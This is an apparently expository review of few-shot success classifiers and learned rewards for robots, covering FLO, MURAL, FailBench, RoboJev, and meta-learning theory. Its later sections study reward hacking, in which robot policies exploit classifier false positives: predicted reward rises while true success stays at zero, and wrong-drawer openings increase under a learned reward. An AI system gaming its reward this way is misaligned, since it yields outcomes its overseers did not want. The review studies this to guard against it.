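Answering yes or no takes little effort, but someone has to be available. The real training runs lasted 90 minutes to four hours, with a question every two to five minutes on average. This seems acceptable for a skill the robot will use for years, but not for a new household task every day.

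Asking about high-scoring images also does less to correct a classifier that is too narrow. If a classifier trained on five near-identical photographs accepts the fork in only one spot, the robot will mostly ask about that spot, and each "yes" will reinforce the mistake. The success images for the book task avoided this problem by showing the book in different slots, and the robot learned to use whichever slot was convenient, usually the nearest.

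### A comparison that would settle the question

None of these experiments varies only the examples. A direct test would give the same classifier six labelled images of each new task, in three versions: six varied successes, six near-identical successes, or three varied successes and three near misses. The test images would have to include many near misses, and the test should count the classifier's false positives separately from the successes it wrongly rejects.

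If the near-identical photographs worked as well as the varied ones, the classifier would be inferring the goal almost entirely from its prior. If including near misses clearly worked better than using six varied successes, the effort saved by asking users only for successes would not justify the lost accuracy. Running the test on a vision-language model with and without the instruction would also show how much of the ambiguity the instruction removes.

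Much of the necessary data already exists. FLO's object tasks come with labelled successes and failures, and some of those failures are probably near misses. The near-identical photographs would be new, but they are the easiest kind to take. FLO would also need separate meta-training for the version with near misses, because its adaptation step has used only successes.

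## How the classifiers fail on tasks unlike their training tasks

A prior learned from earlier tasks helps only if the new task resembles them. The table lists several ways a new task can differ, illustrated with the fork and the plate, and whether Xie and colleagues tested each difference in FLO's object experiment.

| What is new | Example | Tested with FLO? |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A ladle and a tray replace the fork and the plate | Yes, in all 20 tasks |
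| Background | A patterned tablecloth, or an unfamiliar cup nearby | Unfamiliar objects only |
| Viewpoint or robot | The camera sits on the robot's wrist | No |
| Relation | The fork lies across the plate or points at it | No |
| Kind of goal | The plate is clean, or the arm is back at rest | No |

The method could in principle cover the lower rows, because Xie and colleagues define a task broadly enough to include a different environment as well as a different objective. A laboratory could therefore also vary the camera or the robot during meta-training. The upper rows aren't solved either, since unfamiliar background objects were already FLO's most common cause of failure.

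The rows call for different remedies. A classifier should ignore a new tablecloth, and it learns to do so by training with many tablecloths. But a new kind of goal may depend on something the classifier has learned to ignore, and then training with more variety of the same sort makes the problem worse.

### When ignoring the arm becomes a mistake

Xie and colleagues placed the arm at random in their training photographs because "a good objective should ignore the position of the arm." That is right for arranging objects, but not when the user wants the arm back in its rest position, so that people can reach the plate, and supplies photographs of the arm at rest with the fork in various places.

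The earlier two-number model shows what goes wrong. It describes an image by the fork's side $r$ and the arm's side $a$, and after meta-training it predicts $\sigma(wr+b)$ with $w=0$ and $b=-2$, leaving out $a$ altogether. Let $a=-1$ mean that the arm is at rest. The user provides four successes, two with the fork on the right and two with it on the left. The two sides cancel in the gradient for $w$, so only the bias changes:

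$$w = 0, \qquad b = -2 + 4\times 0.881 = 1.524.$$

Every image now scores $\sigma(1.524)=0.82$, wherever the arm is. Four more photographs of the same kind would raise this to 0.99. If the user leaves the fork on the right in all four pictures, the model instead learns "fork on the right" and gives such images 0.99, whether or not they show the intended goal.

A start that uses both numbers, with the same bias, learns this task easily. After the four varied photographs, it gives 0.99 to images with the arm at rest and 0.12 to the others. But it did worse on the fork task, where it couldn't distinguish a misplaced fork from a misplaced arm. Each start suits a different range of tasks, so neither is better in general.

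A real network has some chance of recovering, since adaptation also changes the earlier layers that suppress the arm. But adaptation takes only one or a few gradient steps, and meta-training produces initial weights from which those steps hardly change the arm's influence. Xie and colleagues didn't test a goal of this kind, so the failure is a prediction from how the method works.

The obvious remedy is to add a few tasks about the arm to the meta-training data. This would barely reduce an ideal learner's accuracy on the fork tasks. Suppose that one training task in a hundred is "arm at rest" and the rest are split equally between "fork on the right" and "fork on the left". If the fork is on the left in some photographs and on the right in others, neither fork goal fits, so the learner would infer the arm goal despite its low prior. It couldn't do so if the prior were zero. When the real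 goal is "fork on the right", the arm happens to be at rest in all five photographs only once in 32 sets, and even then the learner would favour the fork goal by about fifty to one. However, somebody has to think of the arm, and of every other feature that a future goal might involve, before meta-training starts.

### What the guarantees for meta-learning assume

The theorems about when learning from earlier tasks carries over to new ones all depend on where the new tasks come from. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011, first published in 2000), Baxter assumes that the learner can sample from an "environment" of related tasks. The learner searches for a restricted set of candidate solutions that works well on many sampled tasks. Baxter proves that, under certain conditions, a set that does well on enough training tasks will also do well on new tasks from the same environment.

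A second result shows why sharing data across tasks reduces the work for each. *Learning Model Bias* (2019), which analyses a similar model, limits the number of examples needed per task when learning $n$ tasks to the order of

$$a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

Roughly, $a$ is the number of examples needed to learn one task once the learner knows what the tasks have in common, and $b$ is the number needed to find that out. If $a$ were 10 and $b$ were 1,000, a single task would need about 1,010 examples, while 122 tasks learned together would need about 18 each.

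Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, prove a more specific bound for a version of MAML. They separate two sources of error: the learner sees only a limited number of tasks, and only a limited number of examples of each. With $n$ meta-training tasks and $M$ held-out examples per task, the expected error on a new task satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

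$$\text{error} \le \text{training error} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(M-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\log\frac{n(M+1)}{\delta}}.$$

Here the training error is the average error after adaptation on held-out examples from the training tasks. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far meta-training has moved the network from a distribution fixed in advance, so it grows as the network stores more about its training tasks.

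With FLO's figures, this bound is too loose to guarantee anything. The object experiment has 122 tasks and about 65 held-out images for each. Even when $D_{\mathrm{KL}}=0$, meaning the network has learned nothing, the second term is 0.53 at 95% confidence, which is higher than the 0.50 error from random guessing. A thousand times as many tasks would reduce the term only to 0.39, because the number of images per task also limits it. The calculation is rough, since Yin and colleagues' version of MAML differs from FLO and FLO's tasks share photographs. Still, FLO's success with new objects has been shown only by experiment, and the theory doesn't explain how it succeeds with so few tasks.

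The 122 tasks are also less varied than they might appear, because each combines a pair of objects with a relation, and the same relation can recur with different pairs. If the training relations were the same eight compass directions as in the tests, FLO learned from many pairs but only eight relations, all of one type. That gives it some basis for handling a new pair, but very little for handling a new type of relation, such as "the fork lies across the plate".

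Even a tighter bound would cover only new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, no matter how many training tasks there were.

Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot tasks, includes a test on tasks unlike the training tasks. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, in which a learner trains on 45 tasks and then has to combine its skills in new ways on five others. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, November 2026) reports a method that roughly matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out tasks in both of its modes. The method did adapt to a new goal that needed only familiar movements, bringing the gripper to a hidden point. These results are only indirect evidence that goal classifiers may also fail on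 unfamiliar tasks, because the method learns a policy rather than a goal classifier, and recognising an outcome should be easier than producing it.

### Solving the training tasks without the examples

Meta-training can also fail in a way that doesn't show in the results on the training tasks. Suppose that in the training data cups always belong to the left of bowls and spoons always belong behind boxes. A network can then recognise the cup and the bowl in an image and check whether the cup is on the left, without using the five success examples. It will correctly classify new photographs of every training task. But it has no stored relation for a fork and a plate, and it hasn't learned to infer one from the examples.

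Yin and colleagues call this the memorization problem. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the network memorises whole tasks rather than individual images. In its complete form,

$$I(\hat y^*;\,\mathcal{D}\mid x^*,\theta)=0,$$

which means that, given the trained network $\theta$ and the new image $x^*$, the examples $\mathcal{D}$ provide no further information about the prediction $\hat y^*$.

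In one realistic test, a network estimates how far an object has turned from its standard orientation. Each object is one task, and the standard orientation is arbitrary, so a network can learn it for a new object only from examples. But a network can memorise the standard orientations of all 50 training objects. Some training runs produced networks that memorised, and others produced networks that adapted using the examples. The memorising networks had lower training error, so someone who chose the network with the best training results would choose one that had memorised rather than one that could adapt to new objects.

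The usual protection is to make the tasks mutually exclusive, so that no single function can solve them all. FLO does this by reusing images across tasks. Many count as successes for one task and failures for another, so no network can label them correctly without information about the task.

If the tasks can't exclude each other, Yin and colleagues add a penalty to the outer objective:

$$\text{outer loss} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,r(\theta)\big).$$

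The method replaces each penalised weight with a random value from a learned distribution $q$, and the penalty grows as $q$ moves away from a fixed, uninformative distribution $r$. Storing 50 orientations in these weights therefore incurs a large penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to the weights that change during adaptation, so the network can take the orientation from the examples without increasing it. If the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the network can't store even what the tasks have in common.

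To measure the effect on classification, they gave every training class a fixed label number, which makes memorization possible. The table shows accuracy on new classes.

| Benchmark | Examples per class | MAML | MAML with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes | 1 | 7.8% | 83.3% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes | 5 | 50.7% | 94.1% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes | 1 | 26.3% | 43.6% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes | 5 | 41.6% | 53.8% |

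On one-example Omniglot, ordinary MAML is barely better than guessing (5%), and the penalty recovers most of the lost accuracy. A simple nearest-neighbour comparison reaches 41.1% and 51.0% on MiniImagenet, which makes the improvement there less impressive. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, also argue for a penalty during meta-training, because guaranteeing that tasks are mutually exclusive is often difficult.

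FLO may be safe, but a system that combines success photographs with written instructions would risk learning to ignore the photographs, which are mostly redundant on the training tasks because the instruction already identifies the task. Yin and colleagues tested a similar setup with sine waves. MAML adapts well when it must infer a wave's height from example points. When they also supplied the height as an input, both MAML and a method that reads its examples as context learned to ignore the points, and did badly when that input was no longer reliable. With the penalty on the weights, the context method's error fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1.

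A robot model with this fault would still follow "put the fork to the right of the plate", but it would ignore photographs showing that the user means right as seen from across the table. The fault is easy to detect. Yin and colleagues measure accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation. This accuracy should be near chance if the network needs its examples. For a model that also reads instructions, a better check is to swap in photographs that contradict its usual interpretation of the instruction and see whether the score changes.

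### FailBench and the move to other laboratories

Of the four approaches, vision-language models should work on the widest range of tasks, because their pretraining is broad. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested this on 2,197 robot attempts, 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes, from 12 real and two simulated public sources. About three quarters of the failures were unplanned, and people staged most of the others or created them by editing recordings.

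Thirteen models received the instruction and a video or still frames of each attempt, and judged whether the attempt succeeded. Six were general vision-language models, two were robotics models, and five were specialized for detecting robot failures. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.50.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had an average accuracy of 0.77 across the sources, or about one wrong judgement in four. Gemma-4-31B, an open model also from Google, reached 0.75. Accuracy varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on the real-robot recordings from RoboFAC but only 0.60 on RH20T, a large collection of remotely controlled movements. A developer who tested it only on RoboFAC would badly overestimate its accuracy on other sources.

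The hardest source was REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers a robot arm through assembly work such as inserting and twisting parts. The 13 models averaged 0.52 there, and none exceeded 0.60 in the main test. With only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 has a margin of error of about nine points, so even the best model was not far above chance.

All five specialists scored below the general models they were fine-tuned from:

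| Specialist | Its score | Its base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to matter, but Guardian's average includes two sources from its own developers, on which it beats its base model. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model 0.639, as one would expect if fine-tuning had taught Guardian patterns specific to particular datasets along with the task. Lee and colleagues had found RoboReward slightly ahead of GPT-5 mini on RoboReward's own benchmark, but even on clips from that benchmark, RoboReward scored only 0.71, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.86.

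RoboFAC's result also shows that an unbalanced test set can make a nearly useless detector look accurate. RoboFAC reports 80.6% accuracy, but 79.7% of its test recordings were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, the model rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes.

### What the detectors can't see

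Navasardyan and colleagues examined some of the errors by hand, mainly those of Gemma-4-31B, whose written reasoning is available. They found no sign that accuracy depended on the robot or on the type of task, such as pushing or folding. The models mostly noticed when a robot had moved the wrong object but mostly missed more physical failures, such as an object released in the wrong place, a gripper that had closed on nothing or a grasp that slipped. The researchers followed no fixed protocol and don't present these findings as a measurement, but they fit the poor results on assembly.

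By this account, the models would usually detect that a robot had moved a spoon instead of the fork, but they might accept a fork that it had put down in the wrong place. "The gripper is holding the fork" would also be hard to judge, because the answer depends on a gap of a few millimetres. In one recording, one camera view seemed to show grapes between the gripper's fingers, but the other two showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success".

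Gemma tended to label ambiguous cases as successes unless something proved otherwise, which produces false positives. Longer reasoning didn't prevent this. Wrong answers averaged 1,868 characters of reasoning and right ones 1,464, perhaps because hard cases lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

Cropping the images raised average balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash looked at four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and marked the region needed to judge the attempt. A second copy then judged the attempt from that region alone. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong, so it is far from reliable for any single attempt. Balanced accuracy rose by 10.7 points on SimplerEnv, a simulated source, but fell on four sources and rose only from 0.567 to 0.591 on assembly.

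With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the region scored 0.784, almost the same as cropping (0.787), compared with 0.768 for the full image. Enlarging the crop to the original image size scored only 0.774. The benefit seems to come mainly from removing distractions rather than showing more detail. That would explain why cropping helps so little on assembly tasks, where the deciding detail may not be visible.

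Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong labels. FailBench counts an attempt from BotFails, one of its sources, as a failure if any frame contains an anomaly, so a robot that slipped and then recovered would count as having failed. Navasardyan and colleagues checked about a quarter of the whole benchmark by hand and replaced wrong or ambiguous cases, which leaves some uncertainty about the labels they didn't check.

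### RoboJev at home and away

FailBench's specialists were mostly small models, so their losses might reflect weak training rather than a general problem with specialising. *RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a much larger effort that fine-tunes an open 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 recordings of robot attempts. For some of the data, an extra penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original model's.

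On 268 new recordings of the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data, RoboJev reached 95.2% balanced accuracy, and the base model reached 88.1% with the same images. Most of these recordings show tasks that RoboJev had trained on. On the 80 recordings of two withheld tasks, unclipping a cable and placing a ring on a peg, RoboJev scored 92.5% and the base model 91.3%, a difference of one recording. Nearly all of the measured gain on this robot therefore came from tasks RoboJev had trained on.

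The advantage disappeared on 459 recordings from laboratories and robot setups outside the fine-tuning data. Chen compares the models by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. RoboJev reached 0.890 and its base model 0.900. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to 0.003, so fine-tuning may have done slight harm or none, and it is unlikely to have helped much. A version trained without the penalty reached only 0.847. If that result holds across repeated training runs, keeping the fine-tuned model close to its base model prevents some of the damage seen in FailBench.

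Chen inspected the test sets during development, which usually makes results look better than they would on fresh data. RoboJev still didn't beat its base model, which strengthens the negative finding.

Thresholds transfer even worse than rankings. RoboJev's predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 3 percentage points on the SO-101 but 15 in the unseen laboratories, where it often underestimated success. Robometer is a more extreme case. In Chen's test, it ranked attempts from unseen laboratories fairly well (AUROC 0.818), but its balanced accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 was only 59.8%.

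Newer general models haven't removed the problem either. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which wasn't part of FailBench, reached 77.8% balanced accuracy on the same 459 recordings. It received only four frames of each attempt, while RoboJev received ten, so it could probably do better.

### Whether success examples would travel better

FailBench and RoboJev test models that receive an instruction and a recording of the attempt but no success examples, so they provide little direct evidence about FLO or a classifier built on pretrained features. Navasardyan and colleagues write that no earlier published evaluation had scored any detector across independently collected sources under one protocol. Each of FLO's three experiments used training and test data from a single setup. The closest evidence on the use of success examples comes from Feng and colleagues' test of ProcVLM. One successful recording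 of each RoboFAC task clearly improved the model's judgements, but the test used a single source and the model also had instructions.

Examples might help, because Navasardyan and colleagues attribute many of the ambiguous cases to the camera's position or to a vague definition of success. Photographs from the robot's own camera address both by showing how a finished task looks from that angle and what the user accepts as finished. They would probably help less when success depends on contact. If the camera can't show whether a peg is fully inserted, example photographs from the same camera won't supply that information.

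Two of FailBench's sources could provide a first test. ArmnetBench has 171 eligible successes across 12 tasks, and the real-robot part of RoboFAC has 244 across six, so most tasks probably have enough to use five as examples and keep some for testing. The same model could then judge the remaining attempts with the instruction alone, with the examples alone and with both. Any threshold should be chosen on one source and applied unchanged to the other, to match the situation of a user who has no failures to calibrate with.

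## What happens when a planner or policy optimizes the classifier

Even a classifier that works on unfamiliar tasks can fail as a reward, because the robot searches for outcomes that score high. FLO, RoboReward and Robometer keep the reward fixed during this search, while Fu and colleagues, Singh and colleagues and *MURAL* keep retraining the classifier on what the robot does. A fixed classifier suits a user who wants to take five photographs and have no further involvement.

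### How search turns rare errors into likely ones

A test set measures how often a classifier errs on images that somebody chose beforehand. A planner compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the highest score, so a single error can be enough to mislead it. Suppose that 100 candidate plans would all fail, and that the classifier has an independent 1% chance of accepting each. The probability that it accepts at least one is

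$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63.$$

If its errors are independent, a classifier that correctly rejects 99% of failing plans will still approve at least one in about 63% of searches over 100 failing plans. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but it rises back to 63% if the planner compares 1,000 plans. Including a correct plan in the batch doesn't help if a failing plan scores higher.

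In practice, the classifier's errors aren't independent, because similar plans lead to similar images. This makes any one search less likely to find an error, but a search that does find one will probably find many plans that share it. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by making rewarded behaviour more frequent, so a policy that happens to be rewarded by an error early in training can learn to keep repeating the same behaviour. This seems to have happened in most of the unsuccessful runs in FLO's rope experiment.

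### A reward that rose without any success

Before letting Demo2Reward rewrite the instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot to put a nut on a peg, using an unmodified vision-language model to judge success at every step. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

But this reward was poor from the start. Among segments of successful demonstrations, the model accepted 5.3% of those where the task was unfinished and only 0.6% of those where it was finished. An attempt lasts 100 steps, so at that error rate a failing robot would collect about five rewards per attempt before it had learned to exploit anything. Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem, because if nine out of ten segments were unfinished, the model would have judged 85% of them all correctly. The run shows how badly a robot can learn from such a reward, but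 it doesn't show that a good classifier fails under optimization.

### Fewer false positives at the cost of missed successes

The rates for another simulated task, putting a can into the right container, show why false positives do so much harm early in training. With the original instruction, the model accepted all of the finished segments and 26.1% of the unfinished ones. Suppose that 10 of a robot's first 1,000 attempts succeed. The model would reward all 10, along with about 258 of the 990 failures, so the share of rewarded attempts that really succeeded would be

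$$\frac{0.01 \times 1.00}{0.01 \times 1.00 + 0.99 \times 0.261} = 3.7\%.$$

With the same error rates, the share would be 30% if one attempt in ten succeeded and 79% if half did. So the reward is least reliable when the robot has the fewest real successes to learn from.

Demo2Reward's new instruction reduced false positives to zero, but the model then accepted only 68.8% of the finished segments. At these rates, every rewarded attempt would be a real success, but about three of the ten successes would go unrewarded. The table shows the rates for four tasks before and after the rewrite. The last column repeats the calculation for the original instruction.

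| Task | False positives | True positives | Real successes among rewarded attempts, if 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can into container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% | 3.7% |
| Square nut onto peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% | 19% |
| Round nut onto peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% | 0.1% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% | No rewards |

These rates come from segments of demonstrations, not from a policy's own attempts. A competent demonstrator doesn't drop the can into the wrong container, so the segments don't include that failure. The search also chose each instruction for its score on these segments, which makes the rates of zero optimistic. If 1% of the policy's attempts to place the can succeeded and the new instruction accepted just 1% of the failures, only 41% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes.

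The robot still reached higher success rates on the can and square-nut tasks with the new instructions than with the original ones, which worked especially badly for the can. For the square nut, the original instruction had a false positive rate of only 1.4%. The new instruction eliminated those false positives but accepted far fewer real successes, and the policy still did better. This suggests that false positives do more harm than missed successes, at least when the robot also learns from demonstrations, as this one did.

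However, the 6.7% may understate how often the model detects success during training. Under the new instruction, an attempt doesn't count as a success if the gripper is still touching the nut, which may be the case in many of the finished segments. In training, the model classified each attempt only at the end, when the gripper may have let go.

The new instructions also matched or beat the original ones on two Meta-World tasks when Gumbsch and colleagues switched to another learning algorithm. When the real arm practiced putting a lid on a pot, success after about 100 attempts was 20% higher with the new instruction than with the original. This is an average of only three runs, but it shows that a reward fixed before practice can work outside a simulator.

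### Why rising success can hide exploitation

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking whether true success rises during training can miss a serious problem. (This is a different group from the Luo and colleagues who train classifiers on about 1,200 images per task.) In the main experiment, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before fine-tuning, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, after fine-tuning with different rewards.

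| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True outcome from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained with the true outcome and 8.3% before fine-tuning. Someone who tracked only success would miss this increase and conclude that Robometer worked.

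Robometer also looked good on the initial policy's attempts. Its AUROC for ranking successes above failures was 0.850. But against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, here about 17%. The numbers imply an AUROC of about 0.91 for the other failures, most of which made little progress. These easy cases hide the one kind of failure that the reward encourages.

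Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its initial behaviour. The ideal policy under such a penalty changes the probability of each attempt $\tau$ according to its reward:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose that the initial policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. If the reward doubles the weight of both kinds of drawer opening relative to the other attempts, the new rates are 26% and 21%. If it multiplies the weight of wrong-drawer openings by only 1.5, they still rise from 14% to 17%. A reward can therefore rank successes above a particular failure and still make that failure more common, because both replace attempts with even lower scores. Much stronger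 optimization would eventually favour the successes in this example, but not if the two scored the same.

In the fork task, a fork to the left of the plate could be the equivalent of the wrong drawer. Most early attempts might not move the fork at all, so a misplaced fork would score well by comparison.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. Luo and colleagues used the same explanation to correctly predict which of three arrangements would lead the robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised these errors from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and removed them in the other two. The check requires only attempts by the initial policy, but someone has to sort them by outcome and anticipate the failures that matter.

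Their remedy is to re-render each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. Pulling the upper drawer further out then earns no extra reward, because the new images always show it partly open, as it was at the start. This needs no labels, but it is much easier in a simulator than with a real camera. It could also hide real damage, such as a plate the robot knocked over while moving the fork.

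### Does accuracy on recordings predict policy success?

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models often lead to better policies. They measured the errors of versions of a reward model from different stages of training, along with the original model, on held-out recordings of three simulated tasks. They then trained robots with each version. The correlation between reward accuracy and policy performance was 0.83.

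That is strong evidence for choosing between versions of one model when the recordings come from the setting where the robot will learn. It is weaker evidence for choosing between different reward models. In Lee and colleagues' test on a real robot, RoboReward had a lower benchmark error than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and also produced better policies, but two models would rank in the same order on both measures half the time by chance.

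RoboReward is more accurate than its base model, Qwen3-VL, on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, but in Gumbsch and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, the unmodified Qwen3-VL led to some successful policies while RoboReward led to none. The benchmark consists of real-robot videos, so accuracy probably predicts policy success only if the test recordings resemble what the policy will produce. The drawer experiment suggests that the recordings must also include enough of the failures that receive high scores.

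An average error also treats a false positive and a missed success as equally bad. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) instead evaluates rewards by precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successes that the model accepts. It argues that a reward needs high precision to avoid reinforcing failures, and enough recall to give the robot something to learn from. This is better, but precision depends on how often the robot succeeded in the recordings. In the can example, the same classifier has a precision of 79% when half the recordings are successes and 3.7% when 1% are. A developer should therefore measure precision on attempts by the policy that is about to be trained.

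### What thresholds and retraining can fix

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold, as in FLO. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robot policies with the help of a learned simulator, found that a fine-tuned vision-language model too often labeled failed attempts as successes when it answered yes or no directly. Requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8 before accepting an attempt substantially reduced false positives. The test was small, with only 22 successful attempts.

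A threshold removes low-confidence errors, but it can't remove high-confidence ones without also rejecting real successes. In a version of the drawer experiment, Robometer's success test with a threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures and 73% of successes. Raising the threshold might well have rejected more successes than failures.

Retraining can correct the classifier's confident errors because the robot's search exposes them. Xie and colleagues suggested retraining after the rope experiment but did not test it. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues' real arm, which solved none of three tasks with a fixed classifier and all three with one that learned from the arm's attempts and a user's answers. However, someone has to label outcomes during practice, or the system has to treat every outcome as a failure, including the real successes. Retraining also changes the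 reward while the policy is learning from it. FLO would need new meta-training before it could learn from failures.

### How MURAL uses uncertainty

*MURAL* builds on the method of Fu and colleagues, which trains a classifier to separate the user's success examples from states the robot has visited. Such a classifier can fit its data perfectly by scoring every visited state near zero, which leaves the robot without guidance. Common ways of smoothing the scores can mislead the robot, for instance by rewarding a position that is close to the goal but behind a wall.

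*MURAL* instead asks how easily the data could accommodate either label. To compute the reward for a state $s$, it does the following:

1. Add $s$ to the data with the label "success", fit the classifier, and note the probability of success that the fitted classifier, $\theta_1$, gives to $s$.
2. Add $s$ with the label "failure" instead, fit the classifier again, and note the probability of failure that this classifier, $\theta_0$, gives to $s$.
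3. Divide the first probability by the sum of the two.

As a formula,

$$r(s) = \frac{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success}\mid s)}{p_{\theta_1}(\text{success}\mid s) + p_{\theta_0}(\text{failure}\mid s)}.$$

If $s$ is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label easily, so the reward is close to 0.5. If $s$ resembles many known failures, the label "success" is hard to fit, so the reward is low.

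The simplest case is a classifier that treats every state separately. If the robot has visited a state $N$ times and the state appears $G$ times among the success examples, the reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

If the robot has visited a state eight times and the state isn't among the successes, the first fit gives a success probability of 1/9 and the second gives a failure probability of 1. The reward is therefore $(1/9)/(1/9+1) = 0.1$. It starts at 0.5 before the first visit and falls to 0.01 after 98 visits. A neural network also generalizes across similar states, so unvisited states that resemble the success examples get higher rewards than other unvisited states.

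This use of uncertainty encourages the robot to try outcomes that might be successes, then removes the reward if the robot keeps producing them. This works only if the classifier is retrained. With a fixed classifier, an unfamiliar failure would keep its reward of 0.5 however often the robot returned to it. A planner with a fixed classifier would need the opposite rule, giving little reward whenever both labels fit well.

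The method can also take reward away from real successes, because it labels everything the robot does as a failure. In the simple case, the reward for a state with five success examples falls to 0.06 after 95 visits. *MURAL* limits this by training on equal numbers of success examples and visited states.

Fitting two classifiers for every state would be far too slow. It took 15 to 21 seconds per state, so one round of training with 1,000 new states would have taken four to six hours. *MURAL* uses MAML to speed this up. From $n$ states in the current dataset $\mathcal{D}$, it creates $2n$ labelling problems, each consisting of the dataset plus one state $x_i$ with a proposed label $y'$. It then looks for starting parameters from which a single gradient step nearly solves any of these problems:

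$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i,\,y'}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}\cup(x_i,y'),\,\theta_i'\big)\Big], \qquad \theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{D}\cup(x_i,y'),\,\theta\big).$$

A reward then takes about 0.009 seconds to compute. A full round takes 39 to 74 seconds, compared with 20 to 48 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

*MURAL*'s formula looks like FLO's, but its meta-learning serves a different purpose. FLO trains on tasks with different goals, such as a cup to the left of a bowl and a spoon behind a box, so the network learns what goals have in common. *MURAL*'s labelling problems all belong to one robot task and differ only in the added state and its label, so the network learns to refit quickly. Earlier tasks don't help a user with a new goal, and *MURAL*'s main experiments used 150 success examples for each task.

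Those experiments covered seven simulated tasks: two mazes, pushing a puck, lifting a ball, opening a door, walking a four-legged robot through a maze, and moving an object with a robotic hand. *MURAL* learned faster than Fu and colleagues' method and often reached a higher success rate. It also roughly matched or beat a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal. In one maze, the older method got stuck behind a wall at a point that was close to the goal in straight-line distance, while *MURAL* found the way around after exploring about 70% of the maze.

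In two further tests, a single gradient step without meta-training worked much worse, and so did a version whose uncertainty estimate ignored the success examples. The robot therefore benefited from knowing what success looked like, not just from trying new things.

The classifiers received coordinates, such as the positions of the arm and the ball, instead of camera images, so they couldn't make visual errors like mistaking a shadow for a fork. The main difficulty was finding the goal. The results are good evidence that uncertainty helps a robot explore, but only weak evidence that it prevents a policy from exploiting an image classifier trained on five photographs.

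### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these experiments compares a fixed and a retrained version of the same few-shot classifier while varying how hard the robot optimizes it. A simulated version of the fork task would suit this comparison because the simulator provides the true outcome. Researchers would give the same five success images to FLO, to a classifier built on pretrained features, and to a vision-language model. They would first measure each classifier's false positives on the initial policy's attempts, counting near misses, such as a fork on the left, separately from attempts that achieved nothing.

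A planner would then choose among 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate plans, and a policy would train for increasing lengths of time. One copy of each classifier would stay fixed. A person would regularly label the outcomes that a second copy scored highest, and that copy would train on the labels. As a control, one robot would train with the true reward. The main measure would be the share of outcomes accepted by the classifier that really succeeded.

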